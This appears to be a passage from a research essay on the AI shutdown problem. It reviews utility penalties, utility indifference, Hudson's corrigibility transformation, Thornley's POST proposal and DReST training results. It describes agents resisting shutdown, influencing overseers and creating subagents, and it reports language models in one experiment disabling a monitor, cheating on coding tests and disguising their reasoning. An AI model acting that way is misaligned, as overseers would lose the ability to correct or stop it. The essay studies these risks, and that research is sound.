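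Another option is a lexical penalty, where the agent first minimises its expected number of interferences and considers its task only to break ties. It would then never interfere for the sake of the task, however high the stakes. This penalty violates continuity, as the stricter Ana does, and has the same problem with small risks. In practice, almost any two plans will differ slightly in how likely they are to affect the button, so the task would hardly ever decide between them. The agent might also prefer to be off, since it couldn't then interfere with anything. If causing its own shutdown counts as interference too, it may just do as little as possible.

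The forum essay *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* uses a utility function that assigns zero to any history in which the agent prevents the button from being pressed or presses it itself. If the task otherwise has positive value, interfering reduces the agent's utility to zero, so the penalty grows with the value at stake. When that value is 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 501 and interfering is worth 0. The utilities are ordinary numbers, so continuity holds. The drawback is that an agent that has interfered once has no reason to avoid interfering again, much as the machine under the corrected version of Shah's formula had no reason to follow its policy after one departure.

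The function also depends on a list of forbidden actions. The essay considers a list of every action that affects the probability of pressing the button. But doing a job well makes people less likely to switch a machine off, so such a list would forbid good work. If the designer leaves good work off the list, she has to say how it differs from the other actions that make her less likely to press the button.

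### Nayebi's ordered utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on bounded stakes too, but includes more than one safety concern. In his basic model, an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human to decide, or turn itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts, which reward it for:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch usable
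3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The first part gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either other action, whatever happens afterwards. An assistant with this utility function violates premise 3 because it cares whether it disabled the switch.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let the value of the task lie between −B and B. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁ on the first part. It can cost at most 2α₃ on truth, α₄ on irreversible effects and 2Bα₅ on the task, so Nayebi requires

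α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Together with his other conditions, this means that if the task has a weight of 1, the weight on deference must exceed 4B, which is 40 if B is 10 and 4,000 if B is 1,000. Because the weights are finite, the arrangement is a set of large penalties and doesn't violate continuity, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. The guarantee could fail if the designer underestimated B.

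Nayebi proves that in the basic model, an assistant that maximises this sum always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch usable. He extends a weaker guarantee to several steps and to assistants that create other agents. In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate each part of the utility function. Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure stays below a limit that grows with the errors in these estimates and in the assistant's planning. He acknowledges that developers would still have to find a way to learn the five parts accurately, including in situations unlike those in training.

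He motivates the design with a proof that no single reward, summed with discounting, can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can replace all its later rewards with a large constant, and some catastrophes earn a slightly positive reward. But the design's five weighted parts also add up to one number for each history. The difference in the basic model seems to come from how heavily this number depends on whether the assistant waited.

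### Making shutdown cost nothing

Since the gain from interfering is (g − f)(U − P), a designer could also try to make P equal to U. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, proposed a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down. In our example, the compensation would raise P from 2 to 10, so the agent would gain nothing by interfering.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes how fragile this is. If the compensation matches what the agent would expect once it has reached the point where someone may press the button, the agent may still prefer to avoid reaching that point. If the compensation makes the agent exactly indifferent overall, anything can determine what it does, such as a slight benefit from using the button's parts for another purpose. In our example, compensation of 9.9 gives the agent a reason to prevent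 the button from being pressed, and 10.1 gives it a reason to cause the press.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to remove the incentive without such exact balancing. In his main example, an agent on a grid wants to reach a target, but the direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If we penalise the agent for refusing requests, it makes a detour to the button. If we reward it for accepting them, it goes back over the tile to trigger more.

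Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse any request at no cost, and then rewards it as if it had refused, whether or not it did. Accepting requests earns a small bonus δ on top. With some invented numbers, let the target be worth 10, the chance of a request on the direct path be one half, and the detour cost 1:

| Action | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
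| direct path, accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| detour to the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| detour to the button, accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent now takes the direct path and accepts any request. The bonus can be tiny however high the stakes are, because accepting and refusing are otherwise worth the same. A δ of 0.01 would be enough even if the target were worth 1,000.

The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and it ignores all later rewards. Hudson calls such a goal non-consequentialist. The reward's size still comes from a prediction of what would happen if the agent refused requests, but the agent values the choice itself, not its results. Hudson proves that, given a rich enough set of actions, every goal that lets people interrupt an agent partway through an action must be non-consequentialist in this sense. This links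 shutdown to process more directly than Thornley's theorem does, though the link depends on Hudson's definitions.

The transformation only discourages interference when the agent would lose something by it, so an agent that could disable the requests without losing anything would have no reason not to. It also needs accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused, and it gives the agent a working means of refusal that we have to trust the agent not to use. Another problem is that the agent may create other agents. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. Hudson's extended version penalises creating agents that don't accept updates, but assumes that we already know which actions create them.

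Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When he also told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When he instructed them to pursue the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, though they still cheated in about 92% of cases. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. This suggests that models can follow the transformed goal when somebody explains it to them, but not that training on such rewards would produce an agent that has it.

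### One interference now or two later

Penalties have another problem, which gets worse as they get larger. Suppose an agent has the utility function

U(t) = v(t) − c · N(t),

where v is the value of its task and N is the number of times it interferes with its button during the trajectory. Its operators want to shut it down briefly to install an update. The agent foresees that the update contains a fault, which will make it block the button on two later occasions. If it resists the shutdown and keeps its present software, it will never interfere again.

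| | Interferences now | Interferences later | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| resist the update | 1 | 0 | c |
| accept the update | 0 | 2 | 2c |

If the task goes equally well either way, the agent resists. A higher c only strengthens its reason to resist, and under a lexical penalty it would resist regardless of the effect on the task. The agent wants as little interference as possible over its lifetime, but the operators wanted an agent that doesn't interfere. Ethics has the same distinction between minimising the number of broken promises and keeping one's own promise today.

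We can get the intended behaviour by having the agent count only what it does at the present step k:

Uₖ(t) = v(t) − c if the agent interferes at step k, and v(t) otherwise.

When the update comes, resisting carries a penalty of c and accepting carries none, so the agent accepts. This leads to two later interferences instead of one now, but a rule against interfering forbids breaking it once even to prevent two later breaches.

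In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that a consequentialist theory must rank outcomes the same way for every agent, so some moral theories can't be turned into consequentialist ones. The agent with Uₖ fails a similar condition for times, because its ranking of two trajectories can change from one step to the next, and this makes it exploitable. Suppose c is 5 and blocking the button on Tuesday would gain the agent 3.2. On Monday, it can give up 0.1 to write a script that will block the button the next day. Tuesday's penalty doesn't count yet, so the agent writes the script. On Tuesday, letting the script run would count as interfering and incur the penalty of 5, so the agent gives up another 0.1 to cancel it. It has lost 0.2 and is otherwise back where it started. We could count writing the script as interference too, but then we would need a list of everything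 that sets up a later interference.

A fixed utility function can avoid the reversal if it discounts both the task and the penalty by the same factor at each step. If the factor is below one half, one interference now outweighs any number of later ones, provided at most one occurs per step. But the agent would then weight a result ten steps away at less than a thousandth of the same result now, so it would have little incentive to do most useful tasks.

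Hudson's agent also considers only the present step, but it has no reason to write the script. Its reward is calculated as if it could refuse Tuesday's shutdown without losing anything, so it gains nothing by giving up 0.1 on Monday. It would also accept the faulty update, because it would lose the bonus if it resisted.

### Whether training can produce the aversion

A designer can write down a penalty, but developers train AI systems by trial and error and can't simply insert a utility function into them. Thornley thinks training them to be averse to manipulating the button can be at most part of the solution, for two reasons.

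He doubts that we could tell whether the aversion was general enough. Suppose we put an agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough attempts it reliably lets the person through. It may have learned not to manipulate the button, or only not to stand in the way. It could still hide behaviour we would dislike, dissuade us with misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. We can train against each of these, but there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, and a patient agent may work hard to find a method we didn't think of.

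He also doubts that we could tell whether the aversion was strong enough. An agent whose aversion works like a penalty of 5 will behave perfectly in training if it never gains more than 3.2 by interfering. Once deployed, it might find a way to achieve its goal more fully than it ever could in training, and the same aversion would then be far too weak.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's model leaves out the request to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but if he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does before anyone has asked it for anything, whereas we need to know what it does after being asked. He therefore adds a step at the beginning of the model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

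A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it continues. For example, an agent might assign a utility of 10 to continuing safely, −2,000 to continuing and causing a catastrophe, and 2 to shutting down. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, continuing has an expected utility of about 9.8. If an urgent request raises that chance to 1%, the expected utility falls to about −10, and the agent prefers to shut down. Like the guest who declined tea after being offered cocaine, the agent has learned something about the outcomes, so it could make this choice with outcome-only utility. But it must already regard the catastrophe as bad and trust the people warning it.

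The request also changes the trajectories. An agent that nobody has spoken to may be indifferent between preventing the button from being pressed and pressing it. If somebody has asked it to shut down, one trajectory now includes defying that request and the other includes complying with it. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences won't be indifferent between these, even if everything that follows is the same. It therefore violates premise 3, and Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to it.

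Thornley could accept all of this, since he offers his theorems as a guide to which premises an agent should violate. He and Thorstad disagree about how likely an agent is to have the necessary respect. Thorstad points out that we need to train a specific aversion to button manipulation only if the agent is otherwise inclined to ignore us. He grants that AI systems won't always do what we want, but thinks that is far from causing a catastrophe after emphatic warnings not to. His argument is limited to such catastrophes, where even modest concern for people gives an agent a reason to stop. It is less reassuring about ordinary shutdowns, where the agent may believe that its operators are making a small mistake.

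Thorstad's extra step also assumes that the request comes before the agent's choice, but an agent may be able to act before the request. Someone who never disobeys her boss can still leave his call unanswered when she guesses what he wants. If our agent would always obey a request, but values shutting down at 2 and carrying on at 10, it gains the same 3.2 by cutting the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1, and it does so before there is any request to respect. Thorstad could answer that an agent with real respect for people would object to evading their requests as well as to defying them. But its aversion would have to cover everything it might do before anyone has asked, including hiding its mistakes and steering the conversation. This is the general aversion that Thornley doubts we could recognise if we had trained it.

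## Agents that compare only trajectories of equal length

Thornley's own proposal doesn't need the agent to have any aversion to manipulating its button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, or POST for short. The length of a trajectory is the time until someone shuts the agent down. POST has two parts:

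1. The agent lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
2. It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

Such an agent can still care only about results. It could rank one-hour runs by how many coins it has at the end, and ignore how it got them and what it did to the button. It gives up completeness instead, since given a one-hour run and a two-hour run, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good.

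### Why the lack of preference is not a tie

Suppose a robot can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short run, or 3 or 4 in a long run. It prefers more coins when two runs are the same length. Under POST, it has no preference between the short run with 2 coins and the long run with 3, so it might pick either.

If the long run gains a fourth coin, the robot still has no preference under POST between it and the short run with 2 coins. If the robot had been indifferent before, it would now prefer the long run, because 4 coins are better than 3 and the long run with 3 was exactly as good as the short run. No utility function can represent the robot's lack of preference, since the short run would need the same utility as both long runs, and one of those is better than the other. Similarly, someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a lawyer will usually still be torn if the lawyer's salary goes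 up by £10 a year.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) define these attitudes by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose each with some probability. Partly because many choices have no status quo, they reject another definition, on which an agent without a preference sticks with what it already has. Their definition also counts an indifferent agent as lacking a preference, so to tell indifference from a POST agent's attitude, we have to add the extra coin and see whether the choice stays random.

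### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent that resists shutdown usually changes the probability of shutdown rather than choosing a trajectory outright. In the earlier button example, an expected utility maximiser raised its expected utility by 3.2 by cutting the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1.

POST alone doesn't determine what an agent would do here. In one common model of incomplete preferences, the agent is a committee that prefers an option only if every member does. Suppose one member thinks long runs are far better than short ones, and another thinks the opposite. They will disagree about whether to give something up for a better chance of a long run, so the committee has no preference about that trade and might make it.

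Thornley therefore adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Take an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y, and let X⁻ and Y⁻ be options it ranks below X and Y respectively. Then, for any probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers

pX + (1 − p)Y to qX⁻ + (1 − q)Y⁻.

The agent won't accept worse versions of both options just to change the odds between them. Cullen and colleagues consider this a plausible prerequisite for competent agency, but it is a substantial assumption that excludes the committee.

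From POST and further conditions, Thornley derives a principle called Neutrality+. For two lotteries X and Y that could each lead to the same finite set of trajectory lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. This is like expected utility with the probabilities of the different lengths taken out. If interfering costs the agent 0.1 however long it runs, the button example becomes:

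| | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | Expected utility | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| interfere | 1.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 11.8 |

Unlike an expected utility maximiser, the Neutrality+ agent doesn't interfere with the button. If carrying on were worth 1,000, the sums would be 1,002 for leaving the button alone and 1,001.8 for interfering, so the agent would still leave it alone. A loss of 0.1 is enough to deter the agent at any stakes, whereas a penalty for interfering has to grow with the stakes. But the agent isn't averse to touching the button itself. It would take the button's parts if they were useful for the task and taking them raised both values by 0.1.

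Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. How careless this makes a robot depends on which events end a trajectory. The robot won't make any effort to look before crossing a road if being hit by a lorry counts as a shutdown, but it will look if the trajectory continues with a broken robot that collects no more coins.

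### A pump without a swindler

Incomplete preferences invite a different money pump from the one against cycles. Suppose our robot faces these choices:

```
          +-- right --> short run, 2 coins
start ----+
          |             +-- carry on --------------> short run, 1 coin
          +-- left -----+
                        +-- press delay button ----> long run, 3 coins
```

The robot has no preference between the short run with 2 coins and the long run with 3, so it may go left. Once there, it has no preference between the long run and the short run with 1 coin, so it may not press the button. It then finishes a short run with 1 coin, when it could have finished one with 2. If it chooses at random with equal chances at both points, this happens a quarter of the time.

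Gustafsson uses the same money-pump pattern to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. An agent that holds A and has no preference between A and B may swap A for B. If it also has no preference between B and A⁻, a slightly worse version of A, it may then swap B for A⁻. Unlike the coffee drinker with her sugar lumps, this agent could just as reasonably refuse either swap. Gustafsson still considers its preferences irrational, because each swap is permissible and together they leave it with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

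In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. A robot that has gone left has turned down a short run with 2 coins, so under this rule it can't take the short run with 1 coin, and it presses the button. This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it has no preference between the two runs still available.

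Sami Petersen proved more generally in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule that keeps it from pursuing a dominated strategy, provided it knows the decision tree in advance. Before acting, the agent picks a plan to which it prefers no other available plan, and then carries it out. Such a plan always exists in a finite tree unless the agent's preferences are cyclic. The agent therefore never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another it prefers.

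If the robot doesn't know the tree, Thornley's rule can forbid every option it has left. Suppose it turns down a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 4 to explore a corridor, where it finds only a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 3. The rule now forbids both. An agent with complete preferences can also find only worse options in the corridor, but it doesn't need to remember what it turned down. In the tree above, it goes left and presses the button if it ranks the long run with 3 coins above both short runs, and it goes right if it ranks the short run with 2 coins highest. A complete ranking is therefore a simpler way to avoid such losses, which gives some support to those who expect capable agents to acquire one.

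In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues side with Thornley and Petersen. They argue that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory, and that we could build tool-like AI systems with "locally coherent" preferences that no utility function represents. A POST agent roughly fits this description, since its preferences can be fully coherent among trajectories of the same length.

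### A rule that depends on the past

A second robot that started at the junction on the left would have the same two runs ahead of it as a robot that came from the start, but it wouldn't have turned anything down, so Thornley's rule would let it take the short run with 1 coin. The rule therefore makes a robot's choice depend on a branch of the tree it can no longer reach, which violates Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability.

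This dependence looks like a concern for process. The robot that came from the start treats "a short run with 1 coin, after turning down 2" differently from "a short run with 1 coin". We can't explain this by including the refusal in the description of the trajectory and saying that the robot prefers the long run to this one, because POST forbids preferences between trajectories of different lengths. So Thornley has to treat the rule as a constraint on choice, like the polite guest's rule against taking the largest slice. The defence of POST against money pumps makes the agent's choices depend on the process, even though POST doesn't give the agent a value for process.

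An awkward side effect is that, once the robot has gone left, it always presses the button that delays its shutdown. If it went left with a probability of one half, the overall chance of a long run is still one half, so it has no bias towards long runs. But an engineer who first saw it after it had gone left would see it reliably delay its shutdown.

Even if Gustafsson is right that looking back is irrational, this would not do much damage to Thornley's proposal. According to the coherence argument about AI, competent agents will have complete preferences because they avoid needless losses. To block that inference, Thornley needs only a way for agents to avoid the losses without complete preferences, whether or not it meets a philosopher's standard of rationality. He would need further argument or evidence to show that an agent will find that way in training.

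### Paying agents to vary their run lengths

Thornley thinks POST should be easier to train than an aversion to manipulation, because a developer can easily observe how long a run lasted and reward the agent accordingly. POST is also fairly simple, which may help it carry over to new situations. He intends POST as a failsafe. If training gives an agent bad preferences between runs of the same length, the agent should at least not resist shutdown.

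Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward for this purpose called DReST, which stands for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. In the i-th round, collecting a coin of value c earns

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of the current length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last factor divides the coin's value by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

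Suppose a short run allows one coin worth 2, and a long run allows one worth 4. Since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1, neither length has a built-in advantage. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has made ten short runs in a row, an eleventh earns it 0.9⁵ = 0.59, while a long run earns 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so the best it can do is pick at random.

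Two scores measure the result. For a policy π,

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(l) · E(C | l) / max E(C | l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent has a run of length l, and C is the value of the coins it collects, with later coins counting for slightly less. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected DReST reward gets the maximum on both scores, provided there is more than one round.

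This proof is relevant to the money pump. If our robot chooses at random at both points in the tree, three quarters of its runs are short, and they average 1.67 coins out of a possible 2, so its Usefulness is 0.75 · 0.83 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.875. To score 1, it must never finish a short run with 1 coin, so it must press the button whenever it goes left. DReST therefore rewards the behaviour that Thornley's rule requires. Cullen and colleagues also show their agents the initial state of the game alongside the current one, which gives them some of the information they would need to follow the rule.

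### Results in gridworlds

The 2025 study trained simple agents on a single gridworld, a board of squares that the agent moves across one step at a time. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the behaviour would carry over to boards the agent had never seen. Their boards range from 3×3 to 5×5 squares and contain walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. They trained neural networks on 976 boards with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. A comparison group, the default agents, received the value of each coin as reward.

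| Agent | Usefulness on new boards | Neutrality on new boards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent scores 0.75 for Neutrality if it chooses one length 79% of the time and the other 21%. Cullen and colleagues accept this as good enough, because the argument from POST to Neutrality+ requires only some real randomness. PPO agents did much better on new boards when they had trained on a greater variety. Those that trained on only 34 boards scored 0.51 for Usefulness and 0.52 for Neutrality, compared with 0.74 and 0.81 for those that trained equally long on all 976.

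The higher Usefulness of the DReST agents surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choices keep an agent from memorising its training boards. They may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Usefulness weights each length by how often the agent chooses it, so if short runs are easier to play well, an agent that often chooses them will score higher. The PPO agents with DReST may also have been better tuned, since the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for them and only 18 for the default PPO agents.

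### Results in language models

For a language model, the game becomes a multiple-choice question. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt told a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that it could reach a coin of value 2 without pressing the button or a coin of value 4 by pressing it. The model then picked one of five courses of action. After training with the default reward, it pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 test questions. After DReST training, it did so 436 times, took the smaller coin without pressing the button 564 times, and never picked an option that wasted coins. When the model was asked to explain its choice, its answers sometimes described pressing the button as optimal and sometimes described not pressing it as optimal.

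Cullen and colleagues then gave the model a chance to influence the person who would shut it down. In one question, leaving the overseer alone meant a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer meant a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. Influence has the higher expected value, 24.5 coins against 23.5, but it yields fewer coins at either length, so a Neutrality+ agent should always refuse. The default model chose influence in 91% of 100 questions and the DReST model in 47%. The drop is large, but a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would also choose influence about that often.

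A later version of the study, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, addresses this problem. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a wider range of tasks. Each of the 2,048 training questions offers a good and a bad run of each length. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, DReST training lowered the probability of choosing a long run from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost always avoided the bad runs.

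In another 500 questions, the models could make a late shutdown more likely by giving something up. They had seen no choices like this in training, where every option had a guaranteed result.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where influence is the likelier choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

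A model that had only become more random would have moved towards 0.5. Qwen moved past 0.5 to the other side, and Llama started below it and moved further away. This is much better evidence for Thornley's prediction that training for POST also makes agents unwilling to pay to influence shutdown. It is still some way from what Neutrality+ requires. On the researchers' own definition, a model that influences shutdown 30% of the time lacks a preference about it, whereas Neutrality+ says that it should prefer not to. (A developer could get closer by always taking the model's likeliest answer.)

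The study also tested whether the models had learned the right reason to refuse to influence shutdown. Qwen was close to indifferent when influence required no sacrifice, and favoured influence when it led to a better result at each length, as a Neutrality+ agent would. Llama was reluctant even then. It seems to have learned something closer to "don't influence shutdown", which may be safer in this setting but isn't the principle Thornley derived.

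POST also doesn't rule out creating subagents, a problem it shares with other shutdown proposals. One reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a POST agent would create them if doing so were a good enough move at every trajectory length. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

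### Thorstad's objection about performance

Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that yields 1 coin and a long run that yields 100. A maximally neutral agent chooses each half the time, so it gets an average of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 100 = 50.5 coins, while always choosing the long run would yield 100. Yet its Usefulness is 0.5 · 1/1 + 0.5 · 100/100 = 1, the highest possible score.

Thorstad objects that POST training makes agents throw away value in this way, and that the loss has no upper limit because we can put as many coins as we like in the longer trajectory. As a share of the coins available, the loss stays below one half when there are two possible lengths, but it can be larger when there are more. If there are ten lengths and only the longest trajectory contains coins, an agent that chooses evenly among them gets a tenth of the coins on average.

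Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, that in both cases he would be better off keeping his tax money, and that he should therefore not pay his taxes. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, a POST agent does the best it can for each trajectory length and ignores its power to change the length. Thorstad calls the resulting loss a safety tax, and doubts that we should accept it before we know how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

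Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure, because an agent could do well on it only by always choosing the longer run. By their definition, such an agent prefers longer runs, and they expect agents with that preference to be liable to resist shutdown. The 49.5 lost coins are therefore a result of the property they were trying to produce.

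Cullen and colleagues also rely on Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose people decide how long the agent runs, and they stop it early 10% of the time. If the agent does as well as possible at each length, it gets 1 coin when stopped early and 100 otherwise, for an expected total of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 100 = 90.1 coins. A maximiser that couldn't affect the length would do no better. The loss in Thorstad's example occurs because the agent controls the length. Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this argument yet, but they plan to train agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and measure how much they achieve overall.

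Neutrality+ may have a drawback even when people control the length. Suppose a plan gains 3 coins in runs that stop after a minute and loses 2 in runs that last all day, and only one run in a thousand stops after a minute. The plan is bad, but 3 − 2 is positive, so an agent that adds up the coins for each length adopts it. A designer can correct this by scaling down the utilities of one-minute runs, since Neutrality+ doesn't require the lengths to have equal weight. But she has to choose the weights in advance, and the agent won't adjust them if early shutdowns become more common.

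Thorstad is right that an agent can get a perfect Usefulness score despite a large loss. How much this matters depends on who should decide when the agent stops. If the operators want the 100 coins, they can let it run. The loss matters when we would want the agent to delay a shutdown on its own initiative, for example to finish a long calculation that a scheduled restart would otherwise wipe out.

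## Whether training produces agents that care only about outcomes

Training might make an AI system care only about final outcomes, even though coherence doesn't require it to. Developers reinforce behavior that gets results and train away the rest. If caring about process leads to worse results, we might expect little of that concern to survive. This argument depends on how training changes a system and how often caring about process worsens results, not on a theorem about rational preference.

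### Pressure towards coherence

The AI researcher Katja Grace made an early case of this kind in reply to Shah, who had pointed out that even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace accepts this point but thinks people conclude too much from it. It shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others, which is enough for forecasting.

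She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer could call coherent from a system that is coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first one. An observer could call these choices coherent by supposing that the assistant likes talking to the gym's sales program. But if the mechanism behind its choices favours gym access, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, the assistant is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

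Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace suggests that after such a conflict, the system may revise its own preferences, its makers may revise them, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. She also guesses that the revised system will resemble the old one. Suppose a creature will trade up to 15 blue balls for a red one but will also trade a red one for 10 blue, so that it can lose five blue balls on every round trip. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about 12 than to start valuing some particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less, so it is more effective at pursuing what it already wanted. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence favours systems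 that look goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and seldom produces twitching robots.

This doesn't yet favour outcome-only utility. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days, and says it faces no obvious pressure from within, because it isn't incoherent. Ana, who would rather bargain honestly for her neighbour's piano than lie, is in the same position if she always gives a lie the same weight.

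If her weights vary, coherence pressure should make her more consistent about honesty without making her care less about it. Suppose she counts a lie as a loss of 0.1 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday. On Monday a lie would gain her 0.15, so she lies. On Tuesday it would gain her 0.25, so she stays honest. If she had lied on Tuesday instead of Monday, she would have gained 0.1 more with the same number of lies. A steady weight of 0.2 would prevent this loss, and she would still care about honesty.

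The makers of a system are a greater threat to its concern for process. In another of Grace's examples, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his assistant then buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The assistant may be coherent, but the owner has a reason to change it. He would have no such reason if he shared its preference about Tuesdays. Similarly, someone who wants her assistant to deal honestly won't want to remove its honesty.

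Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what has to happen before a system reforms itself. The system must detect the conflict, face losses large enough to matter, be able to change its own preferences, and treat the losses as a reason to reform. It could instead infer that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good. Grace adds that people still make the choices Allais described, despite their long evolution. A commenter on her essay suggested that a system might instead refuse one particular kind of trade, which is easier than putting all its preferences in order.

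Shah replied that he had never meant to deny any of this. He was objecting to the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He and Grace largely agreed in the end that coherence arguments can explain how weak goals become stronger, but not where the first goals come from.

Richard Ngo's deeper objection was that nobody can say what it means for a real system to have such internal preferences. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. People do die if they take enough damage, and one could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who tried to design the artificial liver with the most health points would no longer be thinking about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing doctors how to set priorities with health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed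 that it would help with setting priorities, but not with designing livers. His objection applies to the gym example, because without some account of the assistant's real preferences, we can't tell whether it wasted a dollar or paid a dollar for the conversation.

### A prediction about training

More recently, in a comment on Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky objected that the post misses how the argument works in practice. He gives the example of an agent that pays to trade fruit in a circle, much as the coffee drinker did with her cups. He argues that nearly any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalize circular strategies, as natural selection does with organisms. He doesn't expect training to produce an agent that values the trades for their own sake, though one can always imagine such an agent.

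Another participant replied that this argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will behave in dangerous ways, such as gathering resources. Coherence theorems bear only on the second part. The first is a prediction about what AI developers will do and what will result, and the participant thought it quite possibly true. The participant objected to people presenting the theorems as support for the whole argument.

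Part of the ensuing quarrel was about the minor question of whether the phrase "coherence arguments" covers predictions about training. More importantly, Yudkowsky's version is an empirical claim that training produces agents that care only about outcomes, and this could be true of only some training methods.

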